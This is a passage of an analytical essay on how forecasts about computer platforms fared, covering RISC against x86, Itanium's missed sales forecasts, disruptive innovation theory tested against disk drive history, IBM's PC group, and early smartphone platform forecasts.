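Roger Ross, whose company made SPARC chips, announced at an industry conference in 1989 that "the war is over". He pointed out that SPARC had passed $1 billion of installed software, measured by development cost, and that its software was growing faster than that of any other RISC design. Software does tend to decide contests between platforms, but Ross compared SPARC only with other RISC chips, and the PC had far more software than any of them. By 1997 SPARC was still the best-selling RISC chip in workstations, but on the desktop it had fallen behind PowerPC, which Apple had used in its Macs since 1994.

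Nick Tredennick, a processor designer who wrote for the journal, was right in 1991 about the direction of the workstation market. He expected engineering software to appear on PCs, engineers to buy the cheaper machine, and the workstation companies to retreat into niches such as servers. This was another case of indirect entry, as with the minicomputer and the mainframe. Sun did well in servers in the 1990s, but by the last quarter of 2008 its RISC server sales had fallen 18% in a year to $1.08 billion, according to IDC figures reported in The Register's *Itanium*. Oracle bought the company in 2010. Tredennick had set no date, and an investor who sold Sun's shares in 1991 because of his forecast would have missed most of the company's best decade.

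The May 1992 forecast is harder to score. The editors wrote that Intel could increase its PC processor business only if the market grew faster than Intel's share of it declined. That condition was a good guide to the next few years, because the PC market grew enormously. In 1997 the editors judged that Intel's margins and share had both fallen since 1992. The claim about margins is hard to reconcile with Intel's accounts, which show net profit rising from about 18% of sales in 1992 to 25% in 1996, though the editors may have had the prices of particular chips in mind. Intel lost some share to makers of compatible chips in the mid-1990s, but by Mercury Research's count it then stayed above 70% of PC and server processors until 2026.

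In a January 1993 item, the editors expected the price of a 486 eventually to drop below $100, with AMD, Cyrix and Texas Instruments about to increase production. They thought Intel would by then have moved its own business to the newer Pentium and would gradually leave the 486 to the others, as it had done with the 386. This is roughly what happened over the following two years. Intel had to share the instruction set, but it held on because for a long time it was first to each new generation, when prices were highest.

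The journal's best forecasts were about PA-RISC and Alpha. In 1993 the editors argued that HP's refusal to open its design to other makers doomed PA-RISC to "low volume, small R&D budgets, and niche markets". They also expected it to survive for quite a while because of its installed base, and HP was still planning to sell PA-RISC servers in 2008. They thought DEC had done almost everything right with Alpha, including selling the chip to other companies, but had arrived too late. Compaq, which by then owned DEC, decided in 2001 to abandon Alpha.

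A forecaster who knew nothing about chips could have done better than the editors by assuming that x86 would remain the standard PC processor and each challenger would stay in the market where it started. That assumption was right about the 88000, SPARC, PA-RISC and Alpha, and wrong only about MIPS. It was less obviously sound in 1988 than it seems now, because the IBM PC had displaced Zilog's Z80, the standard processor in small business computers around 1980, within a few years.

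### How x86 kept its place

Software was the first obstacle for any challenger. Farquhar, a security professional who has written about computers since 1991, lists the chips that were supposed to replace x86, among them Motorola's 68000, PowerPC, Alpha and Itanium. Farquhar argues that the application that kept people on x86 changed over the years, but in each case it never moved to the new chip. In the 1990s Microsoft's Windows NT ran on MIPS, PowerPC and Alpha as well as x86, but a publisher of accounting software still had to recompile, test and support a separate version for each, and the number of customers rarely justified it.

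*Microprocessor Report* predicted in 1988 that other chips would compete with the 386 by running its programs through software emulators, and suggested in 1990 that faster processors would make emulation practical. DEC's FX!32 emulator let Alpha machines run x86 Windows software. However, emulation used up part of the speed that was the reason for buying an Alpha, and the machine still cost more than a PC.

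Meanwhile, Intel's designers gave x86 most of the benefits of RISC. Their P6 design, which Intel sold from 1995 as the Pentium Pro, translated x86 instructions inside the chip into simpler steps called micro-operations. An instruction to add a register to a number in memory became four micro-operations, one for the load, one for the addition and two for the store. The chip held up to 40 micro-operations in a pool and carried out whichever ones had their inputs ready, often several at once and out of their original order. It then released the results in the original order, so old programs ran correctly. *Itanium a cautionary tale*, a 2005 article, says the x86 exterior "cloaks" a faster RISC-like core.

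Translating x86 instructions takes up space on the chip, but this matters less as chips grow. If the extra circuitry for decoding x86 took a million transistors, it would not have fit on the 386, which had only about 275,000. It would have taken up 18% of the Pentium Pro's 5.5 million transistors, and only 2% of a chip with 50 million, a size the journal's editors correctly expected before 2000. RISC had its biggest advantage in the 1980s, when transistors were scarce. Forecasters who projected that advantage forward assumed it would stay the same size while transistor counts doubled every couple of years.

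The forecasts that the editors reprinted from 1995 are about how fast x86 would become, and none of them predicts that it would soon be replaced. In August of that year John Wharton, a contributor, guessed that the P6 could one day run at 266 MHz, when Intel had so far promised 150. It did reach that speed, though Intel needed a newer manufacturing process.

The third advantage of x86, and probably the most durable, was its sales volume. Designing a processor costs about the same whether the maker sells a thousand or a hundred million. If a design costs $400 million and each chip costs $40 to make, the total cost per chip is $44 for a firm that sells a hundred million and $400,040 for one that sells a thousand.

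| | RISC maker | x86 maker |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 2 million | 100 million |
| Design cost per chip | $200 | $4 |
| Manufacturing cost per chip | $40 | $40 |
| Total cost per chip | $240 | $44 |
| Design budget if each firm sets aside $20 a chip | $40 million | $2 billion |

At a price of $100, the x86 maker earns $56 on each chip and the RISC maker loses $140. The last row matters more for a forecast because it concerns the next generation of chips. If both firms set aside $20 a chip, the x86 maker can spend fifty times as much on its next design and hire enough engineers to overcome the drawbacks of an awkward instruction set. The resulting faster chip then sells in even larger numbers. The RISC makers charged more per chip, but that kept them in expensive machines and held their volume down.

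Markoff and Lohr (2002), in *Intel's Huge Bet Turns Iffy*, quoted an estimate by Steven Milunovich of Merrill Lynch that HP would save $200 million to $400 million a year by dropping PA-RISC and the Alpha chip it had acquired with Compaq. In 2007 the industry sold about 417,000 RISC servers and 8.4 million x86 servers. Even if HP had made all the RISC servers, the midpoint of that estimate, $300 million a year, would have come to about $720 a machine.

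RISC makers made their problem worse by splitting among half a dozen incompatible instruction sets. Each instruction set needed its own chip designs, compilers and software, while their combined sales volume might have supported one. Sutton's argument about the number of platforms applies here too. Some RISC makers reached much the same conclusion in the 1990s, and several decided to rely on Intel rather than unite behind one of their own designs.

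### Itanium, Intel's intended successor

HP approached Intel in November 1993 because its managers no longer thought it economic for a computer maker to develop its own processors. In June 1994 the two companies announced a partnership aimed at 64-bit computing. A processor with 32-bit addresses can use only 2³² bytes of memory, or 4 gigabytes, and large databases were going to need more. Several RISC makers were already moving to 64 bits. Intel could have extended x86 to 64 bits too, but it chose a new instruction set, IA-64, and named the first chips Itanium.

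As a program runs, the P6's hardware looks for instructions that can execute at the same time. With IA-64, the compiler looks for them beforehand, packs instructions into bundles of three and marks which ones are independent of each other. HP's engineers expected this design to do more work per cycle without the complicated circuitry that x86 needed. In an internal contest in 1993, a simulated chip of this type was more than twice as fast as a simulated RISC chip.

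The weakness of the plan is that the compiler has to schedule instructions before the program runs. Suppose a program looks up a customer's record and then does some unrelated arithmetic. The lookup takes a few cycles if the record is already in the processor's cache, a small fast memory on or near the chip, but a hundred or more if it is in main memory. The P6 can do the arithmetic while it waits, whereas Itanium follows a schedule that the compiler fixed without knowing where the record would be. Scientific programs, which step through large tables in a regular way, suited Itanium fairly well, but business programs are much less predictable. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later remarked that the compilers Itanium needed had turned out to be "basically impossible to write".

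Intel had planned to deliver the first Itanium chip in late 1997, according to Markoff and Lohr, but it did not reach customers until 2001. By then the project had cost an estimated $5 billion, and the chip was slower than Intel's own Pentium. Itanium 2, released in July 2002, was about twice as fast but still had almost no software. EEJournal (2011) described Itanium as starting with no installed base, programs or experienced programmers, while Intel's x86 was the best-supported processor in the world. In effect, customers faced the same obstacles to switching to Itanium that had protected x86 from RISC.

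The forecast that Itanium would succeed had a large effect on Intel's rivals. Silicon Graphics, which had bought MIPS, chose to move its workstations and servers to Itanium, and Compaq did the same with Alpha. *Itanium a cautionary tale* credits Itanium with defeating both chip families. The forecast therefore helped to end the use of Alpha and MIPS in large computers when Itanium did not yet exist or had barely appeared. This makes the journal's 1994 forecast for Alpha harder to score, because it came true partly through an event that its editors had not mentioned.

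One potential customer with no such history was Google, which already had about 15,000 processors. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, told chip designers in 2002 that the company cared most about low power consumption, since data centres could use as much electricity as a city. Itanium 2 gave off 130 watts. Schmidt expected large numbers of small, cheap processors to take over the work of big servers, and his forecast held up better over the next decade than most forecasts about Itanium.

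In April 2003 AMD began selling the Opteron, a processor that extended the x86 instruction set to 64 bits, an approach Intel had rejected. Its 64-bit mode had wider registers and twice as many of them. According to Markoff and Lohr, AMD's engineers said the extension needed only 2% to 3% more silicon. The Opteron ran old 32-bit programs at full speed, while Itanium ran them slowly. Even with a new translation layer that Intel planned for 2004, those programs would reach at best 50% to 70% of Itanium's native speed, according to The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future*.

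Itanium buyers needed new software straight away, while Opteron buyers could keep running their existing programs and move to 64 bits later, or never. Microsoft did not ship Windows for Opteron's 64-bit mode until April 2005 (Joyce, 2005, *Wither Itanium?*), two years after Opteron went on sale. In the second quarter of 2004 computer makers sold 60,000 Opteron servers and 5,665 Itanium servers, according to Gartner figures in The Register's *Itanium sales fall $13.4bn shy of $14bn forecast* (2004). Itanium still brought in more revenue, $319 million against $191 million, because the average Itanium server sold for about $56,000 and the average Opteron server for about $3,200. Intel had aimed Itanium at the expensive end of the market, where it benefited least from high sales volume.

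Intel had been secretly developing its own 64-bit version of x86, code-named Yamhill. Early in 2004, Nathan Brookwood of the research firm Insight 64 predicted that Intel would not release it before 2005 because doing so would undermine Itanium. Intel announced it within weeks and shipped it that year, with an instruction set compatible with AMD's. AMD had set the direction of Intel's platform, and IBM had lost control of the PC through the same kind of divided technical leadership. Intel still led the x86 market by a wide margin, and AMD's larger gains came more than a decade later.

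### What analysts expected Itanium to earn

IDC repeatedly forecast sales of Itanium servers and also counted them, so its record is unusually clear. In 2000 it expected sales of $28 billion in 2004. That was about half of the $53.8 billion that Gartner (2001) estimated for the entire server market in 2000, and the chip had not yet been released. IDC counted $1.4 billion in sales for 2004, 95% below its forecast, according to Neowin's *Intel misses Itanium sales mark by $26.6bn*. *Verkoop Itanium-servers ver beneden peil* (2005), in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, gives $1.5 billion.

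| Forecast made | By | For | Expected sales | Sales in the year before the forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | IDC | 2001 | $38 billion | none | under $0.1 billion |
| 2000 | IDC | 2004 | $28 billion | none | $1.4 billion |
| August 2002 | Gartner | 2007 | about $4 billion | under $0.1 billion | probably $3 billion or more |
| Early 2004 | IDC | 2007 | $7.5 billion, cut from $8.7 billion | $0.5 billion | probably $3 billion or more |
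| February 2006 | IDC | 2009 | $6.6 billion | $1.6 billion in nine months | about $4 billion |

Itanium sales for 2007 have to be estimated. In January 2009 the Itanium Solutions Alliance (2009), a trade group, said that sales had exceeded $1 billion in each of the last five quarters. OSNews' *Itanium a special cause for optimism* relays a slightly later statement that the last quarter of 2008 was the seventh in a row, which would put 2007 sales above $3 billion. Reaching IDC's $7.5 billion would have taken about $1.9 billion a quarter. HP sold roughly four-fifths of all Itanium systems by value, and in late 2007 it was taking about $1.6 billion a quarter from its Itanium and older RISC servers combined, so IDC's figure was almost certainly out of reach. The 2009 estimate rests on HP alone, which had nearly the whole market by the end of that year. Its Itanium sales fell from an annual rate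 of $4.4 billion at the end of 2008 to $3.5 billion a year later.

In 2002, Gartner forecast that servers with IBM's Power chips would bring in $8.6 billion in 2007, those with Sun's chips $6.6 billion and those with Itanium $4 billion (reproduced in WHTop's *Itanium Chip Sales Will Lag, Says Gartner*, 2002). That is a split of about 45%, 34% and 21%, which was close to the actual split of 42%, 32% and 26% in the second quarter of 2008.

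IDC's earlier work predicted RISC's decline more accurately than Itanium's sales. Before Itanium's launch, IDC expected 32-bit x86 to take 68.8% of server units in 2002, IA-64 22.2% and RISC only 8.8%, according to ARN's *IA-64 to overtake RISC*. RISC did shrink to about 5% of units by 2007, but the customers went to x86. In the last quarter of 2002, makers sold fewer than 3,000 Itanium servers, judging by the figures in The Register's *Dell 14, IBM 0* (2003).

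### Why the revisions lagged behind the sales

IDC lowered its forecast at each revision, but by much less than sales suggested it should. In early 2004 it cut its forecast for 2007 by 14%. Sales in 2003 had been $479 million, so they would still have had to double every year for four years to reach the new figure. IDC's analysts most likely started with their previous forecast and adjusted it for the latest bad news, instead of starting with actual sales and asking what growth was plausible. Forecasters who work this way can take many years to reach a realistic number, even if every revision is in the right direction.

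The forecasters had some excuse, because Itanium sales were growing fast and almost tripled between 2003 and 2004. Extrapolating from two or three years of such sales would have given a large figure for 2007. But Itanium had started from nothing, and its early growth included HP's own RISC customers switching to it, which they could do only once.

IDC also had doubts about Itanium that its longer-term forecasts did not reflect. In December 2002 it said that 2003 would not be a good year for Itanium, and it did not expect commercial applications to make full use of 64-bit computing until later in the decade. The Register's *IDC forecasts 2003 will be a good/bad year for Itanium* (2003) pointed out that, some months later, an Intel spokesman was quoting an IDC forecast of 25,000 Itanium servers for 2003. Makers sold 18,730 that year.

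A survey of buyers and a spending promise from vendors supported IDC's 2006 forecast of over 35% annual growth for Itanium. Bailey, Del Prete and colleagues (2006) surveyed 501 American managers who bought servers for the IDC report *Customer Perceptions of the Future of Itanium*. About 81% had heard of Itanium, and 24% worked for organisations that had bought at least one Itanium server. More than a third of those who had heard of it rated a purchase in the next 12 to 18 months as highly likely. A group of vendors had just promised to spend $10 billion on Itanium software and marketing by 2010.

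HP customers made up 61% of the sample, though, and among everyone else only 13% had installed an Itanium machine. The survey also counted organisations, so a company with one Itanium server and a thousand x86 servers counted as a buyer. Intentions to buy are also a weak guide to spending. The least encouraging result came from the customers Itanium most depended on, the users of PA-RISC, which HP was discontinuing. Of the 81 in the survey, 35% planned to move to something other than Itanium, most of them to x86. The numbers are small, but they suggest that HP would lose about a third of its PA-RISC customers in a market that was supposed to more than quadruple in five years.

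Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Firms such as IDC sell research to the companies whose products they forecast, and Intel and HP had a strong interest in high forecasts, since software publishers would not write for a chip they expected to fail. There is no direct evidence that this affected IDC's figures, and Gartner, which is in the same business, forecast much lower sales in 2002. In 2004 a newsgroup reader, Robert Myers, asked why anyone still believed such figures, after Khan, in *The great leveling*, had drawn the group's attention to a chart by IBM, an Itanium competitor, in which every IDC forecast was lower than the one before. Myers later called analysts' estimates "a form of intellectual reinsurance", suggesting that a manager who has to put some number in a plan would rather use an analyst's than invent one. This is only an opinion from a forum, but it would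 explain why the errors did not drive away IDC's customers.

IDC was right that servers would need 64-bit processors, but it assumed that Intel's customers would get them through Itanium. This was its largest error, and it had little to do with how IDC revised its forecasts. Once AMD had shown that x86 processors could be 64-bit too, IDC needed to redo its forecasts from scratch, but its analysts only trimmed them. They named Opteron as a threat when they made the cut in 2004.

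In 2002 Michael Fister, the Intel manager in charge of Itanium, said Intel was seeding an architecture that would last two decades. Intel shipped the first Itanium in 2001 and the last in July 2021, a much longer run than its sales would suggest. By 2005 IBM and Dell had stopped selling Itanium servers, but HP's customers depended on them. In 2008 HP paid Intel about $440 million to keep developing the chip until 2014. A further $250 million deal in 2010 extended production to 2017.

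## Disk drives and disruptive innovation as a forecasting rule, 1995 to 2017

High switching costs protected IBM's mainframes and Intel's x86. Makers of hard disk drives had much less protection, because a computer company could choose a different supplier for each new model. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, one leading drive maker after another lost its lead. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied how they fell and derived a general rule for identifying which market leaders are in danger. He called the process disruptive innovation.

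### The rule and the drives behind it

Christensen (1997) says in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that he chose disk drives for the same reason geneticists study fruit flies, whose generations last a day. In most industries a researcher might see one change of leader in a career, but the disk drive industry had several in about fifteen years.

Under the rule, a leader improves its product every year for its most demanding customers, who pay the most. Christensen calls this sustaining innovation. Eventually the product is better than many ordinary customers need. A newcomer then sells something cheaper and simpler, but worse by the usual measure, to people the leader neglects. The leader could make it too, but its best customers don't want it and the profits look small, so its managers invest elsewhere. The newcomer's product improves until it is good enough for the main market, which it then takes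 over. This route is much like indirect entry, but Christensen also explains why good managers fail to block it.

His evidence starts with the 14-inch drives used in mainframes in the 1970s. Two-thirds of their makers never brought out an 8-inch drive, and the rest did so about two years after the newcomers. Every independent 14-inch maker eventually left the industry, although IBM and other computer companies that made drives for their own machines survived.

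| Drive size | First main buyers | Storage at first | What buyers of the older size wanted | Who won the new market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch, from 1978 | minicomputer makers | 10–40 MB | 300–400 MB | newcomers such as Shugart Associates and Quantum |
| 5.25-inch, from 1980 | desktop PC makers | 5–10 MB | 40–60 MB | Seagate, a newcomer |
| 3.5-inch, from 1984 | portable PC makers | about 20 MB | 40–60 MB | Conner Peripherals, a newcomer |
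| 2.5-inch, from 1989 | notebook PC makers | – | – | Conner, already the leader in portables |

Seagate both disrupted other firms and was disrupted itself. By 1985 its engineers had built working 3.5-inch drives, but its marketing staff showed them to desktop PC makers, who had room for larger drives and wanted more storage, so managers shelved the project. Conner sold 3.5-inch drives to Compaq for portable computers, and Seagate did not ship its own until 1988.

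The 2.5-inch drive is the exception. The newcomer Prairietek was first, but Conner soon took 95% of the market, according to Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*. Christensen classed the change as sustaining because Conner's existing customers wanted a smaller drive for their next computers. By this reasoning, a leader should be safe when its best customers ask for the new product, and a forecaster can check in advance whether they are asking.

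Getting a date out of the rule is much harder. Suppose a small drive holds 10 MB and its capacity grows by 50% a year, while the main market wants 50 MB and its needs grow by 25% a year. The ratio of capacity to needs then rises by 20% a year, and the drive catches up in about nine years. If needs grow by 35% a year, it takes fifteen years, and if they grow by 50%, the drive never catches up. These figures are invented, but real forecasts faced the same difficulty, because nobody in 1980 knew how much storage a PC user would want in 1990.

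### Were the drive makers short-sighted?

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used the same industry yearbooks as Christensen and found the same basic pattern. In a 2013 working paper of the same name, Igami pooled the changes from each drive size to the next and found that only about half of the established makers ever moved to a new size, and that those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

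Igami separated three possible reasons. The first is cannibalisation, where a firm's new product takes sales from its old one. If an established maker earns $10 million a year from the old drive and would earn $14 million from selling both, moving is worth $4 million to it. A newcomer that would earn $8 million from the new drive gains all $8 million. The second, pre-emption, instead encourages established makers to move early, because doing so can make the market too crowded for others to enter. Third, either side could have lower costs, since established makers have experience but may also be slow and bureaucratic.

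To measure them, Igami studied the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, when both sizes competed for desktop PCs. Igami used drive prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between sizes, and from this estimated production costs and profits. Igami then found the one-off costs of adopting the new size that best explained the timing of firms' decisions to stay, leave or adopt it.

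Established makers had a lower cost of moving than newcomers, 1.99 against 4.60 in the model's units. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because a newcomer's figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and a newcomer could recover 4.00 by leaving again. Igami could not calculate margins of error for these costs. In the published version, cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap between established makers and newcomers, even though established makers had lower costs and strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals. In the 2013 version, the gap averaged about 10 percentage points, and removing cannibalisation from the simulation roughly halved it.

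Much of what looked like bad management may therefore have been a reasonable calculation by firms that still made money from the old drive. But Igami's model assumes that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and costs would develop, which Christensen thought managers failed to do. So the model can explain most of the delay without short-sightedness, but it can't test whether managers were short-sighted.

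Igami's figures also show established makers that adopted the 3.5-inch drive surviving at a higher rate than newcomers, which complicates the idea that newcomers win. At the peak, ten newcomers and seven established makers that had adopted the new size were producing the drives. By 1998 three of the newcomers and four of the established makers were left. A forecaster therefore had reason to worry about established makers that moved late, but not about established makers in general. Established makers had little time to move, though. In the model, an established maker's chance of adopting the new size in a given year reached 37% in the run-up to 1988 and then dropped to 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making it.

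### Lepore's attack and Christensen's reply

In June 2014 the historian Jill Lepore, also at Harvard, argued in her *New Yorker* essay *The Disruption Machine* that Christensen had picked his cases and their end dates to suit his theory. Her main example was Seagate. In 1997, the year *The Innovator's Dilemma* came out, Seagate was the largest disk drive company, with about $9 billion in revenue, while many of the newcomers Christensen had praised no longer existed.

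Lepore was right about Seagate's later history. Seagate bought Conner in 1996 and is one of the three drive makers left after about a dozen merged over twenty years (Igami and Uetake 2016). Christensen was right that it had mishandled the 3.5-inch drive. In 1987 it would have been correct to forecast that Seagate would lose rank in the newest drives, but badly wrong to forecast that it would disappear. *Disruptive Timing*, a paper in *Management Science*, models a newcomer that chooses when to enter and a leader that chooses when to respond. Its results include such mixed outcomes, with disruption that is postponed, passing or partial.

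Christensen replied angrily, calling Lepore's essay a "criminal act of dishonesty", as Kay reported, and complaining that she had ignored his later books. Michael Raynor, who wrote *The Innovator's Solution* with him in 2003, defended the theory more calmly in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. Raynor described the theory as a work in progress that had improved under constant questioning, and accused its critics of trying to discredit it instead of correcting it.

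Journalists mostly declined to declare a winner. EdSurge's *Disputing the theory behind disruptive innovation* (2014) reported that Will Oremus of *Slate* thought Lepore's cherry-picked counterexamples settled no more than Christensen's cherry-picked examples had. Raynor's defence is reasonable if people use the theory to think about strategy, but awkward if they use it to make forecasts, because a rule that changes after each miss never gets a bad score. The theory's wording also remains unsettled. Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, complained that its core concepts "remain widely misunderstood", and Konno (2026), reviewing the literature and its open questions, still had to propose a new definition.

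### A check of the theory's own cases

King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, used all 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor discuss in the two books, to avoid choosing among them. They consulted at least one expert on each case, promised them anonymity and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of the conversation. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory.

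| Element of the theory | Cases where experts found it |
|---|---|
| Leaders were improving their products | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| Improvement went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Leaders were able to respond | 47 (61%) |
| Leaders floundered, for example by losing a lot of market share | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The theory links these elements in a chain, so they should occur together. The experts found all four in seven cases, compared with the four or five expected from multiplying the four percentages if the elements were unrelated.

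The survey had weaknesses. It used 79 experts for 77 cases, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, so most cases rested on one person's judgement. The question on excess improvement was whether it exceeded what "most customers" could absorb. Christensen's theory requires this of only one group of customers, so the 22% is probably too low. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) also describes the survey's reading of the theory as very literal. These weaknesses have little effect on the result for the last element. Christensen had written that disruptive newcomers displace leaders "nearly every time", but in 29 of the cases he and Raynor had chosen, the experts did not think the leaders had floundered.

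King and Baatartogtokh had expected to find excess improvement in computing, if anywhere, but their computing experts thought it was uncommon there too. Apple's 1984 Macintosh, for example, used a powerful processor to run a graphical interface that was easier for beginners, so the extra speed was useful to less skilled customers. Computers built on RISC processors were also among the 77 cases. RISC helped to displace the minicomputer but not x86.

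The survey also found rival explanations. In at least 30% of cases, so many newcomers had entered the market that one of them was likely to find the best product first. For example, if a leader has a 20% chance of finding it and each of 30 newcomers has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one newcomer finds it is about 79%. Igami counted 178 drive makers over 23 years, so the number of competitors could account for some of the turnover that Christensen blamed on managers.

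### Why explaining falls is easier than predicting them

Suppose that 20 of 100 market leaders fall, and that 18 of those 20 had ignored a cheap, inferior rival, as had 54 of the 80 that lasted. Anyone who studies only the falls will be impressed to find the pattern in 90% of them. But a forecaster who predicts a fall for every leader that ignores such a rival will be right 18 times in 72, or 25% of the time, compared with 20% for predicting that every leader will fall.

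Christensen's cases show roughly how often fallen leaders had faced an inferior product, but not how often an inferior product brings a leader down, because books about fallen companies don't list the inferior products that leaders were right to ignore. Sood and Tellis, who study marketing, criticised the theory for having no predictive model and built one. They found that newcomers attacking from below caused 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook an old one and 25% of those in which a new firm overtook the leader, so a leader that watched only for cheap, inferior rivals would have missed most of its threats.

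Forecasts made in advance are a fairer test. Critics have collected several of Christensen's, and their choice is no more neutral than his.

| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1995: firms that stay with 2.5-inch drives will lose to makers of 1.8-inch drives | by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives | wrong |
| 2000: a fund of disruptive companies, run using the theory, will do well | closed within a year after losing 64% | wrong, over a short period |
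| 2003: ultrasound will disrupt X-ray and other radiation imaging | ultrasound kept to special uses such as prenatal care | wrong |
| 2007: the iPhone will probably not succeed | it did | wrong |

The 1995 forecast is the most informative because it concerned the industry the theory came from. Christensen and his colleague Joseph Bower wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that drive makers were ignoring the 1.8-inch size just as they had ignored earlier ones. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, disagreed in a letter, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks was right, because the 1.8-inch drive never took over the notebook market. The first steps of the theory did come true when the drive found a new market in Apple's first iPod in 2001, but flash memory later replaced it in music players.

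Lepore reported that the Disruptive Growth Fund, which Christensen started with a stockbroker, lost 64% while the Nasdaq index of mainly technology shares lost 50%. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the result comes from one fund in one crash, and a company can be on its way to overtaking a leader while its shares are far too expensive.

Christensen made the iPhone forecast in an interview with *BusinessWeek* in June 2007. Apple was offering a better phone than Nokia's to people who already bought good phones, and he reasoned that established makers would fight hard for such customers and usually win. He applied his rule correctly, but the forecast was wrong. He later explained that the iPhone had disrupted the laptop, as a cheaper and simpler way to reach the internet. That may be true, but then the forecast depended on which market he put the phone in, and nobody could have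 checked that choice in 2007.

There is no scorecard of Christensen's forecasts that includes the successes. The closest thing to a graded test is in Raynor's 2011 book *The Innovator's Manifesto*, in which business students judged new ventures that Intel had backed. Students who had learned disruption theory were better at picking the survivors. This counts in the theory's favour, but the ventures were small businesses inside one company, and the experimenter already knew which had survived. Picking survivors is also a different task from predicting the fall of a market leader.

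A warning can also prevent the event it describes. According to Christensen, Andy Grove, who ran Intel, heard him explain the theory in the late 1990s and decided to defend the cheap end of the PC market, where Intel launched the Celeron in 1998. If the Celeron saved Intel from a cheaper rival, a forecast that Intel would lose that market would have been counted as wrong even though the warning had helped Intel. King and Baatartogtokh recommend treating the theory as a warning rather than a prediction.

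### IBM's PC business and the assets it had to share

Christensen advised threatened leaders to set up a separate unit, free from the parent's habits and customers. IBM did this with the PC before he published that advice. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) uses IBM's experience to argue that a leader can recognize a new market, enter it successfully and still lose it.

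IBM organized its PC group to avoid repeating an earlier failure. When DEC's VAX began to attract business customers, IBM responded with the 4300, whose designers had to satisfy the mainframe division as well as the market. The 4300 was only partly compatible with IBM's mainframes and cost more than its rivals, and most customers preferred the alternatives. For the PC, IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, gave a group in Boca Raton, Florida, its own management and direct access to him. Any executive who objected to the group's plans had to travel to headquarters immediately to explain why, and none did so over the next year.

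The group bought its parts from outside suppliers, sold through shops such as Sears and had a product ready in about a year. It officially forecast sales of just over 200,000 machines. Its managers believed the market was much larger but did not dare tell their superiors, so they chose a number no higher than IBM's total number of installations worldwide. The first models sold several million units. By 1984 the division had more than $4 billion in revenue and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

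The PC's success then caused trouble inside IBM. Bresnahan and colleagues call the problem a diseconomy of scope, in which two businesses do worse inside one firm than they would apart because they must share something that they need in different forms. IBM could give the PC group its own factory, but the group still shared IBM's reputation with the mainframe business. Mainframe customers paid for reliability and close support, whereas PC buyers wanted new machines quickly and cheaply, and working quickly made mistakes more likely. When the PCjr, a home computer, flopped and a later model had faulty hard drives, mainframe managers complained that the PC group was damaging the reputation their sales depended on. IBM's own sales force also resented losing commission to the shops that sold PCs.

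IBM's PC group lost its direct line to the chief executive in 1983, and in January 1985 another division took over its sales to dealers. After that, PC decisions went through IBM's usual consultations. Compaq, not IBM, brought out the first PC with Intel's 386. IBM tried to regain control with the PS/2, a redesigned PC with proprietary internal connections, and in 1988 a group of rivals responded with a standard that still accepted customers' old expansion cards. Bresnahan and colleagues found a similar sequence at Microsoft in the 1990s, when the company built a separate browser group of more than 4,000 people and later folded it back into the older business.

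Cannibalisation explains much of what happened in disk drives but little of IBM's case. A 3.5-inch drive replaced a 5.25-inch one in the same desktop PC, but in 1985 hardly anyone bought a PC instead of a mainframe. IBM was not inattentive or incompetent either. Bresnahan and colleagues warn against assuming that whichever firm won most recently must have been the well-organised one. King and Baatartogtokh, in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, have another objection to the remedy of setting up a separate unit, which is that it ignores what the parent company is good at and whether the new market is worth winning.

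This account at least gives forecasters something to look for. A leader's new business is at risk if it sells to the same customers as the old one but needs a different reputation with them. Someone who noticed this in 1983 could have predicted a fight inside IBM, but not who would win it. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that the conflict had to be settled somehow, but could have been settled in more than one way. They note that booming mainframe sales in the mid-1980s strengthened the mainframe managers' position, and that these managers would have looked far weaker if the same dispute had come in 1978.

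## Phones, Arm and the forecasts for PCs and servers, 2007 to 2026

When Apple brought out the iPhone in 2007, Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones and had been the largest phone maker overall since 1998. Most of its smartphones ran Symbian, an operating system it controlled. By 2014 Symbian had practically disappeared and Nokia had sold its phone business to Microsoft. Phones also gave the Arm instruction set sales on a scale that no rival of x86 had ever had, and forecasters then expected Arm to take over PCs and servers, which changed more slowly than they predicted. They had also underestimated how quickly phones would change.

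### Forecasts for Symbian and Windows Phone

In September 2010 Gartner forecast that Symbian would still be the leading smartphone platform in 2014, with 30.2% of sales against 29.6% for Google's Android (Griffiths, 2010, *Android to challenge Symbian for os domination in 2014, Gartner predicts*). Gartner based this on Nokia's volume and push into cheaper phones. IDC also forecast that Symbian would lead in 2014, with Android on a quarter of smartphones, according to Weintraub (2010) in *The pros weigh in*. Weintraub thought both firms were underestimating Android. A third firm, Informa, expected Android to pass Symbian in 2012, as Fortune's *Analyst* (2010) reported.

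Android phones outsold Symbian phones by 32.9 million to 31 million in the last quarter of 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google's Android dethrones Nokia's Symbian as world's top smart phone operating system* (2011). Informa's forecast was off by more than a year, and the other two firms' forecasts were off by at least four years.

In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone, and IDC and Gartner revised their forecasts. MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015* gives IDC's new figures for 2015, and Mackie (2011), in *Gartner*, gives Gartner's. The table compares these forecasts with Gartner's sales counts, which come from Gartner (2015) for 2014 and from its four quarterly reports for 2015.

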